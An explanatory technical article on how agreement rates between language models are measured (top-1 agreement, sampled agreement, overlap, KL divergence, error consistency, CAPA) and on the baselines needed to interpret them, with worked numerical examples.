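# Agreement rates between language models: how they are measured and what they show about shared representations

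## What is an agreement rate between two models?

The agreement rate between two language models is the share of inputs on which they give the same prediction. Researchers use it to compare models from different developers, to look for signs that one model derives from another, and to judge whether two models are likely to fail on the same questions. Computing it takes little more than running both models on the same text. However, "the same prediction" has several reasonable definitions, and two models can have a high agreement rate under one definition and a low rate under another.

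A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens of thousands of entries. Given some text, called the prefix, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. These probabilities form the next-token distribution. *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (2026) formally defines a model as a function that takes a prefix and returns a distribution over tokens.

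Suppose that two models receive the prefix "The cat sat on the" and that, for simplicity, only three tokens can come next. Model A gives *mat* a probability of 0.5, *floor* 0.3 and *sofa* 0.2. Model B gives the same tokens 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. The most probable token is *mat* for model A and *floor* for model B, so the models disagree, even though their probability distributions mostly overlap.

A model computes each distribution in two stages. The encoder, which is nearly the whole network, turns the prefix into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The readout turns that vector into one score per token and rescales the scores to sum to one. In *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, Picozzi (2026) writes the second stage as $p = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$. Here $h$ is the encoder's vector, $W$ has one row of weights per token,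 $b$ adds a constant to each token's score, and softmax is the rescaling.

### Why researchers compare outputs

Two models can be similar in the outputs of their readouts or in the representations their readouts take as input. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of several dozen measures, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) call the first functional similarity and the second representational similarity. An agreement rate measures functional similarity.

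Many studies compare models by their outputs because this doesn't require access to the weights. A company that sells access to a model through an API usually keeps the internal vectors private, but it has to return answers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, give this as one reason for working with outputs, and add that outputs allow comparison across architectures.

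Outputs also have a shared meaning, since the probability of *mat* is the same kind of quantity in both models. The seventeenth number in A's internal vector has no counterpart in B's, which may not even have the same length. Picozzi points out that applying any invertible linear map to a model's internal vector and undoing it in the following layers leaves every prediction unchanged. Anyone who compares internal vectors therefore has to decide first which differences to ignore. Klabunde and colleagues list six groups of transformations that researchers commonly ignore, from reordering the neurons to any invertible linear map plus a shift. Comparing outputs doesn't require this decision, at least when both models share a vocabulary.

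Klabunde and colleagues warn that two models with similar outputs may still have dissimilar representations, so an agreement rate mainly describes the models' behaviour on the inputs chosen for the test.

### Four ways to count a match

For a single prefix, let $p(t)$ and $q(t)$ be the probabilities that the first and second models assign to token $t$. Each measure below is computed from $p$ and $q$ on one prefix at a time, then averaged over many prefixes.

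**Top-1 agreement** takes each model's most probable token and counts 1 if the two are the same and 0 if they differ. Over $N$ prefixes it is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max_t p_i(t)=\arg\max_t q_i(t)\right].$$

Calculating an agreement rate requires only the models' answers, not their probabilities. Papers often report the complement, called disagreement, churn or jitter. Klabunde and colleagues attribute the measure's popularity to its simplicity.

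**Sampled agreement** is the chance that one independent draw from each distribution gives the same token:

$$\sum_t p(t)\,q(t).$$

For models A and B, this is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.37. Goel and colleagues compute it over the options of multiple-choice questions as the first step in calculating CAPA, a measure that also corrects for chance agreement.

**Distribution overlap** adds up the smaller of the two probabilities for each token:

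$$\sum_t \min\{p(t),q(t)\} = 1-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t |p(t)-q(t)|.$$

The subtracted term is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the two models' probabilities for any set of tokens. Overlap is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with no token in common. For A and B, the overlap is 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.8.

**KL divergence** is a distance of a looser sort:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_t p(t)\,\ln\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}.$$

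The KL divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and has no upper limit. Swapping $p$ and $q$ changes its value, because it weights each token by the first model's probability and grows quickly when the second model gives that token almost no probability. With natural logarithms, the divergence of A from B is about 0.10 nats.

Goel and colleagues argue that comparing single answers can mislead, using two examples with two possible answers each. In the first, one model's probabilities are (0.49, 0.51) and the other's are (0.51, 0.49). In the second, they are (0.99, 0.01) and (0.51, 0.49). The four measures give the following results.

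| Measure | (0.49, 0.51) and (0.51, 0.49) | (0.99, 0.01) and (0.51, 0.49) |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 agreement | 0 | 1 |
| Distribution overlap | 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98 | 0.51 + 0.01 = 0.52 |
| Sampled agreement | 0.2499 + 0.2499 = 0.4998 | 0.5049 + 0.0049 = 0.5098 |
| KL divergence, first model from second (nats) | 0.0008 | 0.62 |

Top-1 agreement is 0% for the first pair of models and 100% for the second. Overlap and KL divergence rank the pairs the other way, because the first two models assign almost the same probabilities, while the second two assign nearly half their probability differently. Sampled agreement is almost equal for the two pairs but, like top-1 agreement, slightly higher for the second. A measure can therefore use the models' probabilities and still have the same fault as one that compares single answers.

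A line of algebra shows why:

$$\sum_t p\,q=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sum_t p^2+\sum_t q^2-\sum_t (p-q)^2\right).$$

Each of the first two sums depends on one model alone and grows as that model becomes more confident. Only the last sum depends on the difference between the models. Between the first pair and the second, the 0.99 raises the first two sums by a total of 0.48, but the larger difference between the models takes away 0.46.

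The same effect lowers a model's agreement with itself. Model A, with (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), has a sampled agreement with itself of 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. Its sampled agreement with B was 0.37, which on its own would wrongly suggest that the two models are very different. A model that put all its probability on *mat* would match A's draws half the time, more often than A matches its own, so 0.38 is not an upper limit. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives an upper limit for each pair, the geometric mean of the two models' self-agreements. Dividing by that limit gives A and B a score of 0.93. It gives the two pairs in the table 0.999 and 0.73, which finally puts them in a sensible order.

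Sampled agreement stays low because the two draws are independent. *Trees from Marginals* (Oda, Mathieu and colleagues, 2026) notes that independent draws need not match even when both come from the same model. If the two draws can share their randomness, the best achievable chance of a match equals the distribution overlap, so identical models can match every time. *DiFR* (2025) uses shared randomness to check whether a provider runs the model it advertises. The verifier repeats the sampling with the provider's random seed and scores how far each token departs from the expected one. For example, a few thousand tokens from Llama 3.1 8B were enough to detect that a server had compressed the weights to 4 bits.

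The right measure depends on how people will use the models. If each model always gives its most probable answer, top-1 agreement measures how often users will see the same answer from both. Overlap directly measures how close the two distributions are, on a scale that is easy to read. KL divergence is common because training already uses it. Pinsker's inequality guarantees an overlap of at least $1-\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, so a small KL divergence implies a high overlap. However, the KL divergence can be large even when the overlap is high. If the second model gives zero probability to a token that the first gives one chance in a million, the KL divergence is infinite, although the overlap may be 0.999999.

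### Setting up the comparison

A researcher can run both models over the same document and compare their predictions at every position, so that both always predict from the same prefix. The researcher can also give both models the same opening and let each continue it, but after the first difference they predict from different prefixes. Small differences also add up over a passage. Two models that match on 99% of tokens, with misses spread independently, would produce the same 100-token passage only 37% of the time. *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* defines the similarity of two models as the total variation distance between their distributions over whole sequences. This is a far stricter standard than measuring the same distance token by token, because an overlap (one minus the distance) of 0.98 after every prefix guarantees an overlap of only about 0.13 across 100 tokens.

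Fixed text, however, tests a model after sentences it might never have written. A compromise is to let one model write the text and compute the other distributions at each step. *Information from coincidences* (2026) does this with a single model under three wordings of an instruction. It samples 80 tokens under the plain wording, then computes the chance at each step that independent draws under all three wordings would match. This extends sampled agreement from two distributions to three.

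That experiment also shows that an agreement rate depends on which prefixes are tested. A three-way match was more likely where the next word was a function word such as "of" or "the". In a random pair of one function-word position and one content-word position, the function-word position had the higher chance of a match 70% to 81% of the time, depending on the configuration. Any competent model can predict many of the tokens in ordinary text, so a high average may reflect the predictability of English more than the similarity of the models. Klabunde and colleagues note that high similarity can come from easy inputs, and that inputs unlike the training data tend to reveal differences. An agreement rate is hard to interpret without a description of its prefixes, and rates from different texts are hard to compare.

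Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Where a Model Sends Its Own Repeated Token*, uses an extreme kind of prefix, a single token followed by itself, and records the most probable next token. Models have room to differ because no sentence makes the continuation obvious, but the resulting rates cannot be used to estimate agreement on ordinary prose.

The formulas above assume that token $t$ is the same in both models, but models from different developers often use tokenizers that split text differently. If one model has *sofa* as a single token and the other builds it from *so* and *fa*, both can predict the same word without their predicted tokens matching. Even within one vocabulary, several token sequences can spell the same text. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) gives an example with four token sequences, of which the first two decode to text A and the last two to text B. One model assigns probability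 one half each to the first and third sequences, and the other assigns one half each to the second and fourth. Their distributions over token sequences have zero overlap, but their distributions over texts are identical because both models give A and B probability one half each.

One remedy is to decode the models' predictions to text and compare the resulting strings. Vera Zúñiga does this using only strings that every model in the group encodes as one token. This shared set shrinks as the models become more varied. It held 3,471 strings for twelve models trained on the same English-heavy collection. Adding one model with a vocabulary of 30,000 mostly non-Latin tokens reduced it to 152.

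Picozzi compares models using a coarser unit, the first byte of the text that follows. For each model, one adds up the probabilities of all continuations that start with a given byte, which gives distributions over the same 256 outcomes whatever the tokenizer. Merging outcomes can raise the overlap but never lower it. For example, *mat* and *mattress* now count as the same prediction. The effect can be severe in English because many tokenizers attach the space to the front of the word, so two models that expect different words may both have a space as their most probable first byte. Multiple-choice questions mostly avoid the difficulty because both models choose from the same short list of options.

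### Near-ties and the noise ceiling

Two runs of the same model on the same prompt often fall short of perfect top-1 agreement, even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most probable token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes this behaviour in commercial APIs. msuiche's *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable* reports the company's figures for a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, which produced 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical requests. All the outputs matched for the first 102 tokens and then began to diverge.

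The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that fast inference software chooses this order based on the shape of the computation, which changes with the number of requests a server processes together. The resulting difference affects only the last bits of a probability. It matters only where the top two tokens are nearly tied, as in the pair (0.49, 0.51) and (0.51, 0.49), but near-ties are common. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested models on twelve combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size, and found that the top two tokens in reasoning models often have almost the same probability. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared token probabilities across several kinds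 of chip and found that they varied least in models whose probabilities are close to 0 or 1.

An agreement rate between two models needs to be compared with a noise ceiling, which is the rate at which one of the models agrees with itself across repeated runs. If a model matches itself on 97% of prefixes and matches another model on 95%, the two models agree nearly as often as two runs of the same model.

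Vera Zúñiga's measurements show that the ceiling on agreement can be well below 1. Reading the same weights in a 16-bit number format instead of a 32-bit one changed the most probable token on about 2% of prefixes for one model and 80% for another. For Pythia-410m, a small open model, agreement between the two formats was 0.71. Its agreement with a sibling trained on a de-duplicated version of the same data was 0.64, which is far below 1 but close to 0.71. The prefixes were unusual, and predictions on normal text are presumably more stable.

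A ceiling is only useful if the rerun varies the same conditions that varied between the two models. When Vera Zúñiga regrouped the prefixes into different batches, none of 18,254 predictions changed in the 32-bit format, but 163 of 3,683 changed in the 16-bit format. A researcher who runs both models on one machine in the 32-bit format may have a ceiling of exactly 1.

Excluding near-ties reduces the noise in an agreement rate, but it can also remove the difference between the models. Vera Zúñiga kept only prefixes where the leading token was ahead by a clear margin. Self-agreement rose to 0.9983 and agreement with the sibling model rose to 0.9981, leaving almost no difference between the two rates, because the models differed mainly on the near-ties. Distribution overlap handles near-ties better, since it barely changes when the top two tokens swap places.

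### Overlap in everyday use: speculative decoding

Distribution overlap also has a commercial use in speculative decoding, a technique that makes large models generate text faster. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2022), by Yaniv Leviathan, Matan Kalman and Yossi Matias, introduced the technique, and DeepMind researchers arrived at it independently in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (2023). A small draft model proposes several tokens. The large target model then computes its own probabilities for all of them in one pass and accepts or rejects them from left to right.

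Let $p$ now be the target's distribution and $q$ the draft's. The target accepts a drafted token $t$ with probability $\min\{1, p(t)/q(t)\}$. After a rejection the software discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement from the probability that the draft had left uncovered, proportional to $\max\{p(t)-q(t), 0\}$. Averaged over everything the draft might propose, the chance of acceptance is

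$$\sum_t q(t)\min\left\{1,\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}\right\}=\sum_t\min\{p(t),q(t)\},$$

which is the distribution overlap.

If A is the target model and B is the draft model, B proposes *mat* 40% of the time and *sofa* 10% of the time, and A always accepts them because it gives both a higher probability than B does. B proposes *floor* 50% of the time, and A accepts it with probability 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. The overall acceptance rate is therefore 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.8. In the remaining 20% of cases, the replacement is *mat* or *sofa* with equal probability, which brings the totals to 0.5 for *mat*, 0.3 for *floor* and 0.2 for *sofa*. This matches A's distribution exactly, so the draft model affects only the speed.

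The acceptance rate that engineers log is thus a measure of agreement on real traffic, and which kind of agreement it measures depends on the settings. When the target always picks its most probable token, as *TVP* (2026) notes, a drafted token is accepted only if it is that token, so the rate becomes a kind of top-1 agreement. *When Does Better Acceptance Pay?* (2026) covers the case where the draft always proposes its own most probable token while the target samples. The chance of acceptance is then the target's probability for the proposed token. Across 27 runs and 38.9 million rounds of checking with the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, the average computed from logged probabilities stayed within 0.001 of the share of tokens that the target accepted.

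These logs are awkward as a general measure of similarity for two reasons. First, *Speculative Speculative Decoding* (2026) defines the acceptance rate as conditional on the target having accepted every earlier token in the draft, so later positions count only when all the earlier tokens were accepted. *When Does Better Acceptance Pay?* finds that these positions mostly hold easy tokens, and corrects for this by grouping tokens by the target's uncertainty before averaging. Second, many current draft models are hardly separate from their targets. The one that Oda and colleagues built for Qwen3.6-27B, which made generation about four times faster, reads the target's internal vectors and reuses its readout. High acceptance there shows that the add-on works, but it is little evidence of whether two separately trained models would agree.

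*Efficient Construction of Model Family through Progressive Training Using Model Expansion* (Yano, Takase and colleagues, 2025) compares complete models with each other. A model family is a set of models that share architecture, data or starting weights, and developers normally train each size from scratch. Yano and colleagues instead trained a 1-billion-parameter model, enlarged it by duplicating weights and layers, trained the result further, and repeated this up to 8 billion parameters. This progressive family took about 25% less computation than an independently trained one, and its members were closer to one another. The KL divergence between the 4-billion and 8-billion models was 0.338, compared with 0.458 for the independently trained pair, and it was also lower for the two smaller steps in size.

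They then kept the progressive 8-billion-parameter model as the target and paired it with two different 4-billion-parameter drafts, each proposing eight tokens at a time on 1,000 prompts from web text. With the progressive draft, the KL divergence was 0.338, the target accepted 93.2% of the drafted tokens, and generation took 7.02 seconds. With the independent draft, the divergence was 0.428, the acceptance rate was 87.2%, and generation took 8.24 seconds. The draft with the lower divergence had the higher acceptance rate, but the acceptance rate could not have been calculated from the divergence. If the divergence is in nats, Pinsker's inequality guarantees only that a divergence of 0.338 corresponds to an overlap of at least about 0.59.

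The two drafts differed in quality as well as ancestry. The progressive 4-billion model was slightly better at predicting text, which could explain part of its advantage, but not all of it. Yano and colleagues trained another progressive family with learning rates adjusted to model size. Its 4-billion and 8-billion members beat the first progressive family on all seven benchmarks, but the divergence between those two models was slightly higher, at 0.352.

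## How much agreement follows from accuracy alone?

Two models that answer most questions correctly will give the same answer to most questions, even if they have nothing else in common. An agreement rate on questions with known answers therefore needs a baseline, usually chance agreement, which is the rate that two models with the same accuracies would reach if their errors were unrelated. There are several ways to calculate chance agreement, and the choice can determine whether two models look very similar or barely related.

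### The limits set by two accuracies

Suppose that every question has one right answer, and that two models answer shares $a_1$ and $a_2$ of the questions correctly. The first misses a share $1-a_1$ and the second a share $1-a_2$. Even if they never miss the same question, both are right on everything that remains, and there they agree. Agreement is therefore at least

$$1-(1-a_1)-(1-a_2)=a_1+a_2-1,$$

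or zero if this number is negative.

Accuracy also sets an upper limit on agreement. On at least a fraction $|a_1-a_2|$ of all questions, the more accurate model is right and the other is wrong, so their answers differ. Agreement is therefore at most $1-|a_1-a_2|$.

Two models with 97% accuracy must agree on at least 94% of questions, while two models with 60% accuracy may agree on anything from 20% to 100%. An agreement rate of 94% would therefore be remarkable only for the less accurate pair. If one model has 90% accuracy and the other has 60%, they must agree on between 50% and 70% of questions.

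### Error consistency

The standard correction comes from research on vision. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) asked whether image classifiers and people get the same pictures wrong. They recorded only whether each answer was right or wrong. The observed overlap $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of items on which both are right or both are wrong.

If the errors are unrelated, both models are right on a share $a_1a_2$ of the items and both are wrong on a share $(1-a_1)(1-a_2)$, so the expected overlap is

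$$c_{\text{exp}}=a_1a_2+(1-a_1)(1-a_2).$$

This is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82 for two models with 90% accuracy, and 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 for two models with 50% accuracy. Error consistency is the overlap beyond this expectation, divided by the most that is possible beyond it:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

The formula is Cohen's kappa applied to right and wrong answers. Social scientists use kappa to compare two people's ratings. Here it is 0 when the models' errors are unrelated, 1 when they miss exactly the same items, and negative when they share fewer errors than chance predicts. An observed overlap of 0.90 gives a kappa of 0.44 for the two models with 90% accuracy and 0.80 for the two with 50% accuracy.

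The correction matters most when accuracy is high. Suppose two models each answer 97% of 1,000 questions correctly, so each makes 30 mistakes. If the mistakes are unrelated, the models share about one, and the overlap is 0.942. If they share ten, the overlap rises only to 0.960, but kappa rises from 0 to 0.31. Kappa is also noisy at this accuracy, because each additional shared mistake raises it by 0.03. Geirhos and colleagues therefore simulated unrelated observers to find the range of kappas that chance alone produces, which is wide for accurate observers on short tests.

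The upper limit on agreement also limits kappa, which, as Geirhos and colleagues write, "corrects for accuracy but is not independent from it". If two models have accuracies of 0.9 and 0.6, their expected overlap is 0.54 + 0.04 = 0.58 and their highest possible overlap is 0.70, so their kappa cannot exceed 0.12/0.42, or about 0.29. A kappa of 0.25 is nearly the maximum for these two models, but it would be modest for two models of equal accuracy.

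The limits are easy to overlook. To explain a choice between two versions of kappa, Goel and colleagues give an example of two models with accuracies of 0.2 and 0.8 that agree on 50% of a set of two-option questions, for a kappa of 0.26. This is impossible, because models with those accuracies can agree on at most 40% of the questions, which limits kappa to 0.12.

### Different ways of being wrong

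Error consistency counts two wrong answers as a match even when they differ. Suppose two models miss the same half of a multiple-choice test but never choose the same wrong option. Their error consistency is 1, the maximum, although they give the same answer to only half the questions.

Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues (2021), in *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?*, showed that the choice of measure can change the conclusion. Measured by error consistency, a transformer made more human-like mistakes than a convolutional network, the older design for image recognition. But when the researchers compared which categories each system mistook for which others, the convolutional network was closer to people.

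CAPA has the same form as error consistency, but it distinguishes between different wrong answers and uses the models' probabilities. Its observed term $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the sampled agreement over each question's options, averaged over all $N$ questions.

For the expected term, let $\bar p$ and $\bar q$ be the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option, and let $k_i$ be the number of options in question $i$. Then

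$$c_{\text{exp}}=\bar p\,\bar q+(1-\bar p)(1-\bar q)\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{k_i-1}.$$

The fraction $1/(k_i-1)$ is the chance that two models choosing at random among the wrong options choose the same one. CAPA is again $(c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}})/(1-c_{\text{exp}})$.

Cohen's original kappa estimates chance agreement from how often each rater uses each category. Goel and colleagues couldn't simply apply it to the answer letters, because option B in one question is unrelated to option B in the next. They built CAPA to study whether AI judges favour models similar to themselves and whether mistakes become more alike as models improve.

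When only final answers are available, a researcher can assign probability 1 to the chosen option. The average probabilities then become accuracies, and the observed term becomes top-1 agreement. If two models each have 80% accuracy on four-option questions and agree on 75% of them, the expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3 = 0.653, so CAPA is (0.75 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or 0.28. With two options, only one answer is wrong, so CAPA equals error consistency.

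A simpler alternative, agreement when both models are wrong, is the share of jointly missed questions on which they choose the same wrong option. Its baseline is $1/(k-1)$ for questions with $k$ options, or 1/3 for four options. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) use it in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* because shared correct answers don't count toward it.

These measures can rank the same models differently. For all three pairs in the following table, both models have an accuracy of 0.8 on four-option questions, and they agree on 75% of the questions.

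| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Only one right | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| CAPA | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Error consistency | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Agreement when both are wrong | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Error consistency is highest for pair 3, whose models most often miss the same questions. Agreement when both are wrong is highest for pair 1, whose models rarely fail together but nearly always give the same wrong answer when they do. CAPA is the same for all three pairs because it depends only on the models' accuracies and their total agreement. Publishing the four shares listed at the top of the table would let readers calculate whichever measure they need.

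When CAPA is computed from probabilities, a model can score 0 against an identical copy of itself. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.7 on every question and each of the three wrong options 0.1. The observed term is 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52, and the expected term is 0.49 + 0.09/3 = 0.52, so CAPA is 0. Real models are more confident on some questions than on others, which raises the score. Goel and colleagues prove that a model's score against itself always stays below 1 when its probabilities are spread over several options, and they don't regard this as a problem. Still, a CAPA of 0.3 between two models is hard to interpret without knowing what each model scores against itself.

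### Popular wrong answers

Both CAPA and the both-wrong baseline assume that unrelated models spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. Test writers try to make wrong options tempting, but some are usually more tempting than others.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined the 160 questions in a ten-option benchmark that all 37 of its models answered incorrectly. If the models had chosen at random among the nine wrong options, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular one. All 37 models chose the same wrong option on one question, and 36 did so on six others.

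Kim and colleagues applied their measure to two public leaderboards. Among 71 models on four-option questions, the average pair chose the same wrong option on 60% of the questions that both missed, against a baseline of 33%. Among 349 models on questions with three to ten options, the average was 42%, against a baseline of 13%.

These gaps are large, but much of them could arise because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Suppose that in every four-option question, one wrong option attracts three quarters of all errors and the other two split the rest equally. When two models with otherwise unrelated errors are both wrong, they would then choose the same option 0.75² + 0.125² + 0.125² = 59% of the time, close to the observed 60%. The observed rate is therefore evidence that models favour the same wrong options, but not that any two models have more in common than the tempting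 options explain.

### Do similar mistakes indicate similar mechanisms?

Geirhos and colleagues wanted to learn how a system works from its errors. They reasoned that two systems with the same strategy should fail on the same items, so similar errors are necessary for similar strategies. They also said that similar errors are not sufficient. For example, the sorting procedures Quicksort and Mergesort return the same list by different steps.

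In practice, researchers often infer similar mechanisms from similar errors. Geirhos and colleagues found kappas of up to 0.79 between convolutional networks and concluded that the networks all seemed to use fairly similar strategies. Goel and colleagues cite them for the idea that mistakes can serve as a proxy for mechanisms that can't be studied directly.

Inferring different mechanisms from different errors is safer than inferring shared mechanisms from shared errors. On pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, the kappa between people and ResNet-50, a standard network at the time, was 0.07, while the kappa between two people averaged 0.33. But the inference still requires answers that don't vary from run to run. If a model samples its answers and has the same 80% chance of being right on every question, two runs of that same model have an expected kappa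 of zero.

The gap between people and machines has since narrowed on some tasks. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 vision models on recognising objects from their silhouettes. Thirty-four were more accurate than the human observers, and four of those matched the human panel's error pattern at least as closely as two people typically match each other's. They say that such agreement doesn't imply human-like internal mechanisms.

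The main reason for caution is that questions differ in difficulty. Suppose that two models each answer half of the items correctly with probability 0.95 and the other half with probability 0.55, independently of each other on each item. Both have an accuracy of 0.75, so the overlap expected from accuracy alone is 0.5625 + 0.0625 = 0.625. The actual overlap is 0.905 on the easy half and 0.505 on the hard half, which averages 0.705. Kappa is therefore 0.08/0.375 = 0.21, although the models have only the difficulty of the items in common.

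An identity from Athreya and Malladi shows that this is a general property of kappa. If $x$ and $y$ record each model's results, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong, then

$$\kappa=\frac{2\,\mathrm{Cov}(x,y)}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Error consistency is a rescaled covariance, so anything that makes both models succeed on some items and fail on others raises it. In the example, each model's chance of success is 0.2 above or below its average, so the covariance is 0.2² = 0.04 and kappa is again 0.21.

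Difficulty can have a much larger effect than that. In *Trivial or impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) trained thirteen variants of one image network, changing the architecture, the training method, the random starting weights or the order of the data. Kappa stayed around 0.7 whatever they changed. All thirteen networks classified the same 48.2% of the images correctly and got the same 14.3% wrong.

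Those two groups of images account for most of the kappa. The networks' average accuracy was 69%, so they must have been right on about 56% of the remaining images. If their errors on those images had been unrelated, kappa would still have been about 0.57.

Meding and colleagues then removed the images that all networks got right or all got wrong. Kappa fell sharply, in many cases almost to zero. They concluded that the uneven difficulty of the images had hidden real differences between the networks.

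However, this test selects images by the outcome it then measures. With only two networks, removing every image on which both were right or both were wrong would leave no overlap, however similar the networks were. Using more networks reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. If all thirteen get the same images wrong because they learned from the same pictures, those images count as "impossible" and are removed.

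### Baselines set item by item

A natural reply to the difficulty objection is to put difficulty into the baseline. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, do this with item response theory, which test designers use to score exams. Each model $j$ has an ability $\theta_j$. Each item $i$ has a number $d_i$ for how easy it is and a number $a_i$ for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The probability of a correct response is

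$$\Phi(a_i\theta_j+d_i),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. They fit these numbers to the data, subtract the fitted probability from each actual result, and measure how strongly the remainders of two models correlate. They also count each answer option as a separate item, so the baseline can absorb popular wrong answers as well as hard questions.

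They applied this method to versions of the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used, with 72 and 451 models. When the method did not account for item difficulty, most models appeared strongly correlated, as they did under the baselines of Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues. Accounting for item difficulty shrank the correlations substantially, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

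This doesn't settle the matter, because researchers estimate a question's difficulty from the models they happen to test, so it depends on the sample. When Jo and colleagues fitted the baseline to OpenAI's models alone, the correlations between those models became indistinguishable from noise, although the models presumably share training data and design. Any question that all of them missed counted as hard. As the researchers added other companies' models, some of these questions turned out to be hard mainly for OpenAI's models, and the correlations reappeared. In a controlled experiment with simpler classifiers that predicted people's incomes, forty closely related classifiers likewise looked unrelated until different kinds were added to the comparison.

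Jo and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any agreement between models. For example, a baseline could give each model its own probability of success on each item, set to 1 where the model was right and 0 where it was wrong. It would then reproduce the results exactly, leaving no agreement to attribute to shared behaviour. In their data, the correlations the baseline left unexplained moved towards zero as they allowed models to have more kinds of ability.

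Jo and colleagues recommend deciding in advance, on theoretical grounds, what the baseline may explain, and then checking whether the result holds under several reasonable baselines. If it doesn't, the next step is to find out what the richer baseline accounts for. On the leaderboard with 451 models, a baseline with two kinds of ability sorted the models into two clusters. These clusters corresponded better to developer and model family than to subjects such as mathematics or reading, so the baseline counted kinship as a kind of ability. They concluded that some of the shared behaviour on this leaderboard is real. For the leaderboard with 72 models, they couldn't tell whether the models were nearly independent or so alike that the method couldn't detect the similarity.

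A different design estimates the baseline from models outside the pair. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compares 38 models and finds that pairs that write differently share modestly fewer wrong answers. Among cases where at least one model in a pair is wrong, it measures the share in which both give the same wrong answer. This share is the product of joint failure, the chance that both are wrong when at least one is, and error agreement, the chance that they then give the same wrong answer.

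The expected value for error agreement is calculated from the other 36 models, question by question. If those models' wrong answers to a question usually coincide, a match between the two models being compared adds little to their score. Suppose this expected value is 0.6 for pair 2 in the table above. Two unrelated models with 80% accuracy would both be wrong on 0.04/0.36 = 11% of the questions that at least one gets wrong, so the expected rate of shared wrong answers is 0.11 × 0.6 = 0.067. The observed rate is 0.05/0.30 = 0.167, which gives a chance-corrected score of 0.11. If the wrong options were equally attractive, the score would be 0.13.

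This baseline accounts for tempting options but not for hard questions, because the expected rate at which both models fail is still calculated from their overall accuracies. If all 38 models learned the same misconception from the same websites, the baseline will include it, so the score for any two models will leave it out.

Whether to correct for question difficulty depends on how the result will be used. A company that uses one model to check another needs to know how often both will fail together, regardless of whether that happens because the question is hard or because the models are related. Someone who wants to infer a shared mechanism has to correct for difficulty first, but the correction may also remove part of the mechanism's effect.

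### When there is no single right answer

All of these corrections need a correct answer for each item. For short open-ended answers that can be checked against a reference, Goel and colleagues suggest setting the expected agreement to $a_1a_2$, because two unrelated wrong answers would almost never be the same string.

A baseline based on accuracy doesn't work for next-token prediction, because the "correct" token is whichever one the writer used, and many others would have been reasonable. In one children's story, the sentence "Roxy loved to" continues with *climb*, but a small language model predicted *play*, which counts as a mistake when scored against the text. If a second model also predicts *play*, their agreement shows only that both have learned what characters in children's stories love to do. Jo and colleagues say it remains unclear what baseline would suit free-form text.

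*Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) compares a transformer's predictions with those of n-gram rules, which predict the next token by counting what followed the same few tokens in the training data. Nguyen used up to seven preceding tokens and let each rule ignore some of them or treat them as wildcards, which gave 378 rules. For "Roxy loved to", the rule that best matched the transformer looked for sentences that began with any one word followed by "loved to", and it also predicted *play*.

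For each prefix, Nguyen selected the rule whose distribution was closest to that of a transformer trained on the same data. The selected rule and the transformer had the same most probable token on 79% of predictions for children's stories and 68% for Wikipedia. The transformers were small, with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters. The transformer trained on stories predicted the actual next token 69.6% of the time, so it matched the selected rules more often than it matched the text.

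These percentages overstate how well n-grams predict a transformer, because the rule was chosen from 378 options after the transformer's output was known. Nguyen calls the result a description and not an explanation. A fairer comparison uses a single rule fixed in advance, which always predicts from the longest run of up to seven preceding tokens that occurs in the training data. This rule matched the transformer on 56.7% of predictions for stories.

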